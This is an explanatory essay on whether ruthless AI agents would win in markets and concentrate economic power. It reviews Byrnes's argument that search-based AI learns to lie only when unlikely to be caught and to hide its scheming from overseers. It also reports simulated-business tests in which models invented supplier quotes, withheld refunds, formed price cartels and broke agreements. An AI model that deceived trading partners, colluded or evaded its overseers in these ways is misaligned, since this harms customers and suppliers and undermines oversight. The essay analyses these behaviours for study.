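# Would ruthless AI agents win in markets, and would that concentrate economic power?

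## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In business, it can look for suppliers, set prices, answer customers and negotiate contracts for a principal, the person or firm it acts for. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) repeat a sample instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Such an instruction sets the goal but lets the agent choose how to reach it.

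Some writers on AI safety expect that advanced agents would choose any means that paid, lying and breaking agreements included, and that such agents, or firms run by them, would therefore come to dominate the economy. The claim has four premises:

1. Advanced AI agents would be ruthless.
2. Ruthlessness wins in markets.
3. Restrained rivals cannot match it.
4. A win turns into lasting concentration of economic power.

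Byrnes (2026) states a stark version of the first premise in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves it, unless someone invents a technique to prevent this. One of his examples of the ability he has in mind is an AI that can found, grow and staff innovative companies for years on its own. He does not predict the same ruthlessness from today's language models, whose abilities he thinks come mostly from imitating people.

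Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, supplies much of the reasoning for the next two premises. He imagines companies giving their agents side-constraints, which are rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. A careful company tells its agent "never break the law", while a less careful one says "don't get caught breaking the law" or lets its agent risk a fine that is smaller than the profit. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general, even if it seldom breaks the law. This is right for a lone decision-maker in a fixed situation, who can always ignore an extra option. In a market, however, suppliers and customers who know that an agent is free to cheat may refuse to deal with it, in which case it loses business.

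*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes a similar argument about the companies that develop AI. Developers who slow down for safety give unscrupulous competitors an advantage, and competition is likely to make even those who want to take care act less carefully. This does not clearly support the claim, because if restrained firms drop their restraint, nobody gains an edge from ruthlessness and the market may stay about as concentrated as it was. Ruthlessness can produce a dominant winner only if restrained firms cannot or will not copy it, and cannot make up for it in some other way.

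Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that most of this is argument without experiment, and they built a small test case. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model and differing only in their written instructions, sold answers to arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable survivor's. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word fragment) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule rewarded mistakes, but the agents that survived were those that wrote little, and they were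 bad at arithmetic. In a control version, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy did not fall, so the rewording alone does not explain the drop.

No agent in the experiment knew the payment rules or knew that it could go bankrupt, so the decline did not require scheming. But the trait that spread was inaccuracy rather than deceit, and it spread because agents were paid whether or not their answers were correct. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite work closer to the claim, in which Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. Those agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Whether this carries over to real markets depends a good deal on how often buyers check.

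Economic power could also become concentrated without ruthlessness. Human firms run into limits as they grow, such as slow communication and unmotivated staff, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that these limits may not bind firms made of AI agents. The cost of building the models may also be enough by itself to concentrate power. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a 2026 forum post, grants that ruthless strategies would probably win if many equally intelligent agents were drawn at random and left to compete for survival, but its author does not think anyone is building that world. The post argues that training a leading model is so expensive that only a monopoly or an oligopoly (a market with a few sellers) is plausible anyway. So if a few AI firms came to own most of the economy, that alone would not show that the claim was right.

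### Ruthlessness on two scales

An agent is ruthless if it will use any means that benefits it, including deceit and breaking agreements, and gives no weight to others' losses. These two traits can vary independently.

For the attitude to others, suppose that an agent tries to make this sum as large as possible:

own profit + w × other's profit

The number w is the weight that the agent puts on someone else's profit. Any w above 0 makes the agent considerate to some degree, and at w = 1 it values the other's profit as much as its own. At w = 0 it is indifferent. At w = −1 it is spiteful and values a dollar the other loses as much as a dollar it gains itself. Such weights are standard in economic theory. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, for example, treats both attitudes as a weight on other people's payoffs relative to one's own. An agent can have different weights for different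 people, such as a positive weight for its customers and zero for its rivals.

An agent's attitude to methods is the list of profitable methods it refuses to use, which might include lying, breaking a contract or breaking the law. A ruthless agent has w = 0 towards everyone and an empty list. An agent shows restraint if it has a positive w towards someone or refuses at least one profitable method.

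Byrnes calls the attitude he expects "callous indifference", which means that w is 0, not negative as it would be under malice. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, meaning that the agent wants this for its own sake. A ruthless agent ruins a competitor only if it profits from doing so, whereas a spiteful agent will accept a loss to do so. Hendrycks makes the same distinction with an example from biology, in which male lions kill cubs fathered by other males and so spread their own genes, without any malevolence.

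Competing hard does not make an agent ruthless, and neither does caring only about profit. A firm with a better product or a lower price can bankrupt its rivals without deceiving anyone. A trader who cares only about profit but will not lie has w = 0 and one entry on the list of refusals.

An agent's behaviour often doesn't show whether it is ruthless, because ruthless agents often benefit from honesty too. Byrnes argues that strong optimisation turns the rule "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Agents with these two rules behave the same way wherever lies are discovered, and differently only where a lie would benefit the agent and probably go unnoticed.

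If an agent cuts its price from 40 to 38 and takes some of a rival's customers, the rival loses money and the customers save some, but nobody has lied or broken a promise. Both an indifferent agent and a scrupulous one would do this, so the price cut is not evidence of ruthlessness. It would look different if the agent engaged in what economists call predation, which means selling below its own costs to drive the rival out and then raising prices.

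Now suppose the agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered the same goods for 8, when no such offer exists. This is deceit for gain, and a restrained agent with lying on its list would have refused. But language models sometimes state falsehoods by mistake, and an agent that has garbled its records is unreliable rather than ruthless. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the false statements tend to favour the agent.

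An AI agent fails to answer a customer with a valid refund claim. It keeps the money, breaks the terms of sale and disregards the customer's loss, so it looks ruthless on both scales, but a badly run firm with a neglected inbox would do the same. The pattern of refunds would settle whether the agent is ruthless. If it pays customers who threaten to sue or post a bad review and ignores the rest, it is paying only when that is profitable.

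### Concentration and market power

Concentration is how much of the sales, wealth or productive assets a few owners hold. For sales in a single market, economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more, so one firm with 70% of sales and three with 10% each score 5,200, slightly more than two equal firms.

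Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. It often accompanies concentration, but ten firms that secretly agree on a high price have market power even though their market's concentration index is low. A highly concentrated market can also have almost no market power, as when two firms undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs. Hadfield and Koh point out that large AI-run firms need not have market power, and that any they do have need not harm consumers.

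The claim about ruthless agents extends from single markets to ownership across the economy. As a baseline, Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company currently earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

### A market with two firms

In a simple example that combines these ideas, two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Economists call this Cournot competition and still study it, for example in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025).

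Each unit brings in the price minus 10, so a firm's profit is

own output × (90 − own output − rival's output)

An ordinary firm is one that maximises its own profit given what its rival does. If the rival makes 30 units, the two factors in the formula add up to 60 however much the firm makes, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So the firm makes 30. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900. If the firm made 25 or 35 instead, it would earn 875.

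The rival faces the same calculation, so the two outputs form a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. The firms do not need to trust each other or talk. If one firm started at 20 units, the other's best response would be 35. The first would then move to 27.5 and the second to 31.25, and both outputs would get closer and closer to 30.

A monopolist in the same market makes 45 units, charges 55 and earns a profit of 45 on each, or 2,025 in total. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) shows that in markets of this type the firms' joint profit is greatest at a particular total output, which is 45 here. Two ordinary firms make 60 units between them and earn only 1,800 together, so a price agreement is tempting because it could raise their joint profit by up to 225.

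| | Two ordinary firms | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 60 | 45 |
| Price | 40 | 55 |
| Profit per firm | 900 | 2,025 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With many competitors, the price would approach the unit cost of 10, so even the two ordinary firms have some market power. Losing one of them would raise both the price and the index, and the survivor's profit would more than double.

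The weight w also has a definite effect in this market. A firm that puts weight w on its rival's profit does best by making (90 − (1 + w) × rival's output) ÷ 2. With the rival's output held at 30, the results are:

| Weight w | Own output | Price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (considerate) | 15 | 55 | 675 | 1,350 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| −1 (spiteful) | 45 | 25 | 675 | 450 |

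The spiteful firm gives up 225 of its own profit to reduce its rival's by 450. It loses money because the table assumes the rival keeps producing 30 units regardless, whereas the case for aggression depends on the rival backing down. The considerate firm also gives up 225, and its customers pay 55 instead of 40. Being considerate to a competitor can therefore hurt customers, so it matters whose losses an agent takes into account.

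Firms in the example can choose only their output, so they cannot lie or break contracts. The example can show how indifference and spite affect prices and profits, but not how deceit does.

### Who would be dominant

The claim that ruthless AI agents would win leaves open who would end up with the money. It could be a single AI system acting for itself, but that system would need to control property. Hadfield and Koh discuss making this possible by giving AI agents legal personhood, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. The alternative they describe is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for what it does.

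A firm could run many agents without any such change in the law, and it could be very small. Hadshar observes that running Amazon takes 1.5 million people, and expects AI workforces to let small groups attempt things on that scale without persuading large numbers of employees. In this case the ruthlessness may come from the principal. Hadfield and Koh note that people can, in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human negotiator's, and they warn that principals who choose them for bargaining advantage could set off a race to the bottom.

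Economic power could also go to whoever owns the models the agents run on. Hadshar expects that AI companies or governments with access to the best systems could end up with most of the power to earn money. The usual index might not show this. Suppose twenty shops each have 5% of a market and all rent their agents from the same developer. The shops' market scores 20 × 5² = 500, which is very low, while the market for the agents scores 100² = 10,000. If the developer can charge the shops nearly everything they earn, it holds the economic power in the shops' market even though it sells nothing to the public.

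## Whether advanced AI agents would be ruthless

An AI agent could turn out ruthless because of the way it finds actions that work, because its training rewarded deceit, or because its principal told it to be. Byrnes's argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is about the way a very capable AI finds actions that work. It runs as follows:

1. An AI that can found and grow companies for years must have some way of finding effective actions, because random actions would almost never build a company.
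2. Only two ways work in practice: searching for whatever achieves a goal, and imitating people.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.
4. Superintelligence will therefore rely on search.
5. An AI that relies on search is ruthless unless its designers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

### From search to ruthlessness

Byrnes calls search "consequentialism". The AI has something like desires about the future and looks for actions that will fulfil them. Developers have two main ways to build such a system. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In model-based planning, it predicts the results of many possible actions and takes the one that scores best. Neither method rules out deceit by default. Either kind of system will favour misleading a supplier if that raises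 its reward or score, and the supplier's losses or the lie itself will count against the action only if the designers have included them in the scoring.

Designers would presumably try to do that, and Byrnes's example of lying shows why they might fail. Trainers can only punish the lies they notice. Suppose that a sales agent earns 10 points for a lie and loses 50 whenever its trainers catch one. If they catch one lie in ten, the agent loses an average of 5 points per lie, so it still gains by lying. If they catch three in ten, it loses an average of 15 and does better by being honest. An agent that learns to maximise its score will therefore lie wherever its chance of getting caught is below one in five. It will have learned "it's bad to get caught lying" instead of "it's bad to lie", as its trainers intended. Raising the penalty to 500 would lower the threshold to one in fifty but not remove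 it.

Byrnes thinks the same thing happens to kinder goals, because an AI rewarded when a person is happy has a reason to drug that person by force. He cites the experience of researchers who used these methods before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind post on specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective in a way its designers did not want. Such cases show that search exploits gaps in an objective, but they are weaker evidence that the gaps will always be large enough to leave an agent indifferent to everyone.

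In pretraining, its first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate people by predicting text they wrote. Most people are not ruthless, so a good imitator of them is not ruthless either. Byrnes therefore exempts today's models, which he thinks still rely mostly on pretraining. A reader of another of his posts, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, picks out two of his reasons for thinking so. The first is that imitation teaches a model something with every token, while reinforcement learning (RL) needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. The second is that RL may mostly teach a model when to use ways of reasoning it has already learned from people.

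Byrnes argues from history that imitation will run out. People invented language, science and the whole modern economy with roughly the brains they had in the Stone Age and without examples to copy. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would make comparable progress. To do so, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this would have to depend on whether the ideas achieve something. As the models kept learning this way, what they had absorbed from people would matter less and less.

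This leaves two possibilities. Language models may keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, in which case developers will eventually build superintelligence using another kind of AI that relies on search. Or developers may find a way to make language models rely on search. Byrnes expects the first, but he thinks the resulting AI would be ruthless in both cases.

People complicate Byrnes's argument, because he thinks human brains also rely on search, yet most people care about others. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. So search does not have to produce ruthlessness. Byrnes says a way to build caring AI probably exists, and he is looking for one. His prediction is about what happens if developers build superintelligence before anyone finds it.

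### Objections and replies

In the comments on the post, readers disputed nearly every step of the argument. One asked how Byrnes knows that search and imitation are the only two sources of ability. Byrnes allows that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He expects he would have heard of any other promising approach because many people would be working on it. That is a reasonable guess about current research, but it gives little assurance about what future research will find.

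In a related proposal, developers could let a model think for a long time, train its successor on the best results that showed no sign of ruthlessness, and repeat the process. Byrnes predicts that each round would introduce mistakes that later rounds would build on, so the models would get worse. The commenter answered that only systematic mistakes would accumulate, and that each new model might be better at noticing its own biases. They disagree about whether imitation can go far beyond human data, and developers could test at least part of this by trying the proposal.

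Levoso objects to the same step for a different reason. People invent things, so a model that imitated people well enough would invent things too, and it might also have their social instincts. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, or at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has invented. He compares the task to a relay of people from a time before linear algebra, each of whom works for an hour and leaves notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent the subject, because an hour is too short even to absorb the notes.

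Levoso also pointed out that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning. Another commenter asked whether well-behaved models would change Byrnes's mind once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes answered that what matters is whether it has made pretraining irrelevant, not how much computing it uses. He said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped imitation altogether and still got a model that wasn't ruthless, and probably confused if a model wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, but either result would still count against his view.

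Other commenters accept that advanced AI will learn by pursuing goals but deny that this has to make it ruthless. One cites character training, which teaches a model to behave like a described character, such as an honest assistant. This commenter thinks the good character is more than 50% likely to survive if developers continue the training while the model learns new skills. Byrnes replies that character training depends on pretraining. In human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are, so a model trained on it will tend to follow such a promise with honest behaviour. If people always lied after promising honesty, the same training would produce a dishonest model. He therefore sees less reason to expect the method to work the further a model moves from its human data.

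Developers could instead have a second, unchanging model judge the first one's behaviour. Byrnes thinks that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the model to fool the judge, and that weak training would eventually fail to pull the model back. The main question is therefore whether goal-directed learning overwhelms everything else as it continues. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, another sceptical post, argues that reasoning models do something different from playing a character, but grants that Anthropic's model Claude has kept a somewhat similar character through reinforcement learning. That is some evidence that goal-directed learning doesn't quickly overwhelm everything else, though Byrnes is talking about far more learning than Claude has had.

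The same defender of character training suggested that a model's existing values could guide what it learns. People choose projects that fit their values, get better at them, and often notice when success has taken them away from what they cared about. Byrnes's general answer is that open-ended learning needs a standard of success to keep it on course, and that enough learning from that standard will make the model maximise it. The human comparison does not settle the question. On Byrnes's account, people keep their values partly because their brains reward them for social behaviour throughout life, while an AI might start with values but have nothing to renew them.

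A further objection, specific to lying, is that a policy of breaking rules whenever nobody is looking may earn less than following them if safe opportunities are rare and the punishment is severe. Developers can also inspect everything an AI does, stage fake opportunities to cheat, and try to read its internal workings. In the sales example, these measures would raise the chance of catching a lie above one in five almost everywhere, and looking for the exceptions might then not be worth the effort. Byrnes answers that a superintelligent AI could work out what its overseers look for and behave well whenever they might be watching. If they found signs of scheming inside it and trained against those signs, he thinks they would teach it to hide its thoughts. His critic expects detection to keep pace with AI's abilities, but Byrnes doubts it.

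A goal-seeking system can also be safe because it considers only a narrow domain. One commenter notes that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would not have sacrificed a pawn to save humanity. It would not have bribed a judge either, because it could consider nothing outside the chessboard. The commenter thinks someone could build a superhuman stock trader with the same limitation. Byrnes agrees that narrow systems are possible but replies that developers will build broad ones as well. In markets, an agent that only sets prices could stay narrow, but one that runs a company has to deal with staff, suppliers, customers and regulators, so there are many more people it could deceive.

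Byrnes does not argue that ruthless AI would beat kinder AI. When a commenter suggested that ruthless agents might never gain much power if others refused to deal with them, he called the topic interesting but said he expects 100% of superintelligent AIs to be ruthless. If he is right, ruthlessness might help AI agents against people, but it could not explain why one AI-run firm beat another.

### When competition rewards deceit

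Deceit could also spread among ordinary language models if companies train them to win customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in simulated sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronics product from Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty customers with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts on the two pitches and chose the one they preferred.

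The simpler form of training taught the model to produce pitches like the ones most customers preferred. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. The election task used biographies of real candidates and simulated voters, and the social media task used news articles and simulated readers. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

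Sales pitches from Llama trained with text feedback beat those from the untrained version 55.9% of the time, a gain of 5.9 points over an even split. The table shows the gains from this training and the share of messages that the checker marked as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two).

| Task and model | Gain over an even split | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
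|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The summary figures in *Moloch's Bargain* sound more dramatic than the detailed results. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These rises in deception are relative to low starting rates. The 188.6% rise, for example, was Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. Llama's sales rose 6.3 points after the simpler training, which increased its misrepresentation by 5.7%.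 The 14.0% rise followed training with text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 points. In the elections, Llama gained the 4.9 points in votes, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points.

Even so, El and Zou, who also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour, found that harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure they checked. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though engagement rose. By contrast, after the simpler training, the misrepresentation rate in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while their success against the untrained version improved by less than a tenth of a point.

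It is therefore hard to say how much of the success came from deceit. The trained model described one watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. That claim could have helped sell the case, but a social media post that changed a death toll from 78 to 80 looks more like an error. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The training therefore improved the pitches for human readers as well as simulated ones, but false claims may not explain the preference, since most of the trained model's pitches contained none that the checker noticed.

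The simulated customers saw only the pitches. They could not check the product, return it or warn anyone else, so a false claim could win a sale without any risk of losing one. Those conditions favour deceit about as much as a market can, yet the increases in sales misrepresentation were below one percentage point. However, the training was short, and it was ordinary commercial training that a company could run without wanting to deceive anyone. Heavier training might increase misrepresentation further, or false claims might level off once buyers learned to distrust them.

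### When the principal asks for it

An AI agent can act dishonestly without any change in its character if a dishonest principal instructs it to. Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using tasks in which people could earn more by cheating, such as reporting a die roll. People asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal than when they had to specify exactly what it should report. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions specific to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

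Misreporting a die roll is a minor lie, and a model that does it might still refuse to help with a large fraud. The difference between models and people still matters, because staff who refuse are one limit on what a ruthless owner can do. Suppose a fraud needs the help of five employees, and each independently has an even chance of refusing. All five would comply only once in 32 attempts. If five AI agents each independently comply nine times in ten, the fraud goes ahead 59% of the time. Five copies of the same model would probably not decide independently, so if one complied, the others probably would too.

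The finding about broad goals is also relevant to instructions like the one to make $1 million on a retail platform, because they neither request nor forbid deceit. A principal who would be ashamed to tell an agent to lie to suppliers can instead tell it to maximise profit and let it decide how.

### Disposition and obedience

An agent with a ruthless disposition will deceive anyone, including its principal, if that serves its own goal. A ruthlessly obedient agent serves its principal faithfully and does whatever the principal wants, however much that harms others. Its weight w is high for its principal and zero for everyone else.

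Suppose an agent runs an online shop and a supplier accidentally pays it 1,000 too much. If the principal has told the agent to return overpayments, an obedient agent returns the money. A ruthless agent keeps it if nobody is likely to notice, and may hide it from the principal too. If the principal has told the agent to keep whatever it can, both agents keep the money, and an observer who sees only the accounts can't tell them apart. An experiment that tells an agent to make money by any means therefore reveals little about its disposition. Researchers would also need to tell agents to act honestly, in situations where dishonesty is profitable and seems unlikely to be detected.

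Byrnes predicts AI with a ruthless disposition, which would not care whether its programmers and users live or die. Köbis and colleagues instead found that the AI they studied was obedient. The models El and Zou trained don't fit neatly into either group. They made more false claims despite instructions to be truthful, but any extra sales would have benefited the seller. A company could profit from such deceit without anyone there asking for it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

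If agents are obedient, their principals get the profits and decide how ruthless to be, so an honest owner can have an honest firm. Wealth would tend to go to people who can afford many agents and are willing to give them harsh instructions, or to the developer, if it can make the models put its interests first. One commenter on Byrnes's post asks whom AI is supposed to be aligned to, and trusts neither the heads of AI companies nor governments to decide. Another replies that a person in control of an obedient superintelligence could help everybody while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight preference for helping people over harming them would be enough. That may be true of someone who has already won, but it is less reassuring if the owner still has competitors to beat.

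If agents have a ruthless disposition, owning them is a much less secure source of wealth. They may run a firm dishonestly even if its owner is honest, and they may cheat a dishonest owner along with other people. They would pass on profits only while they needed the owner's money, legal standing or computers, so the owner's share would depend on how well the owner could monitor them. A firm run by such agents could dominate a market and still leave its shareholders with very little.

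## What AI agents did when told to run a business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives language models a business to run, then publishes what they earned and how they behaved. In its main test, Vending-Bench 2, a single agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. The agent has to find and bargain with suppliers, keep the machine stocked, set prices, deal with complaints and pay a daily fee. Epoch AI notes in *Vending-Bench 2* that some suppliers are adversarial and deliveries can go wrong. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology news site TechFeed. The score is based only on the final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs.

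In the other version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They compete for the same customers, who almost always choose the cheapest option. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money.

V2 Radio, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the agents' instruction: "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year of operation". Dishonesty under this order is better evidence of an agent's obedience than of its disposition. But all the models receive the same instruction, so it can't explain why some behave much worse than others.

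### Lies to suppliers, customers and rivals

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished the solo test with an average of $8,017. V2 Radio reports $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but the model had also bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. Opus 4.6 also claimed that others had quoted it 50 to 80 cents for chips, though no such quotes existed.

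A discount of that size can nearly double what a small shop earns on a drink. If the drink costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15, the shop earns 65 cents. With 40% off, the drink costs 90 cents and the shop earns $1.25.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, lied to customers about paying refunds. In the Arena, it persuaded its three competitors (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. It sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

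Some of this conduct isn't ruthless. Marking up scarce stock involves no lie, and a scrupulous trader might do it. The cartel took money from customers through a kind of agreement that US law forbids. But a cartel raises the profits of all its members as long as they keep to the agreement, so an agent that wants to pull ahead of the others has to break it or find another advantage.

Opus 4.7, the next version, behaved much as Opus 4.6 had, but it lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena in April 2026. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics. Altman was promoting his own company's model, but the result came from Andon Labs. Opus 4.7 invented price quotes to use against suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both agents received hundreds of refund requests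 for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 was much more honest than Opus 4.7, although it took part in price cartels.

The refunds may not have cost GPT-5.5 much. If 300 customers each wanted $2.50 back, refunding them all would cost $750, less than a tenth of what Opus 4.6 had at the end of its year. Being truthful with suppliers could cost much more, since a lower price won by lying would apply to everything the agent buys. GPT-5.5 did both and still won, so an agent does not need to deceive suppliers or cheat customers to beat one that does.

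In June, Andon Labs still ranked Opus 4.7 first in the solo test, so the less honest agent was ahead when each worked alone and behind when they competed. The solo test rewards buying at low prices, and inventing quotes may help with that. In the Arena, an agent also has to match its rivals' prices, and lying to a supplier doesn't help it predict what those rivals will charge next.

### Better conduct and lower scores

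Andon Labs found that the next model, Opus 4.8, showed none of its predecessors' deception or power-seeking and fixed prices less often. But it did much worse than earlier Opus models in the solo test, and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. These results seem at first to show that honesty hurts performance.

Most of the mistakes Andon Labs describes have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership", more than Opus 4.6's average balance at the end of a year. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

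Andon Labs suspected that memory was part of the problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that reaches the limit has to replace its history with a shorter summary. On the highest setting for reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to summarise more than twice as often. It did much better on a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs had changed only this setting, so the model's values can't explain the whole drop in performance from Opus 4.7.

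Bargaining is harder to classify. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, partly by inventing quotes. Some of that gap may therefore come from Opus 4.8 being more honest. The rest may come from it being more willing to accept what others say, which would also explain the payments to fraudsters. Training a model to be more agreeable may make it both less deceitful and easier to cheat. A cleaner experiment would use one model and vary only whether it is told to be honest.

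Claude Fable 5, tested in June 2026, returned to the ruthless tactics of earlier models but did not match their results. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Yet it scored below Opus 4.7 in the solo test at every level of reasoning effort, and in the Arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If honesty had been the main thing holding Opus 4.8 back, a less honest successor should have overtaken it in the Arena.

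Across the five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in its earlier test. Andon Labs then compared the two Claude models in a separate set of business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is only suggestive, because two equally cartel-prone models would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test).

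Part of the difference could also come from how many emails the models send. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. After adjusting for the total number of emails, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

### Eleven broken agreements

Claude Opus 5 took the lead in the solo test in July 2026, with an average final balance of $11,182. It also competed in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed reported that Sol finished the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

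Opus 5 earned $11,182 in the solo test, where it had no rivals. It came a close second in the Arena, where it broke agreements with rival agents. Several press reports mix up these results. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first among the three competitors, with $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the same sum to a year of competition in which Opus 5 broke its agreements with rival agents.

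The three agents in the Arena knew they were dealing with other AIs, but not which model ran which machine, because they used human pseudonyms. They could report each other to the site's management, which never intervened.

Sol began by proposing that nobody sell a certain drink, which cost $1.50 to buy, for less than $2.15. It then charged $2.14. A rough calculation shows why one cent was worth a broken promise. Suppose 300 customers want the drink and always buy from the cheapest machine:

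| Prices | Each agent's profit |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 100 × $0.65 = $65 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 300 × $0.64 = $192 for the cheapest, nothing for the others |
| All three charge $2.14 | 100 × $0.64 = $64 |

Undercutting nearly triples an agent's profit, but only until the others match its price. After that, every agent earns slightly less than before, and each has the same reason to cut again.

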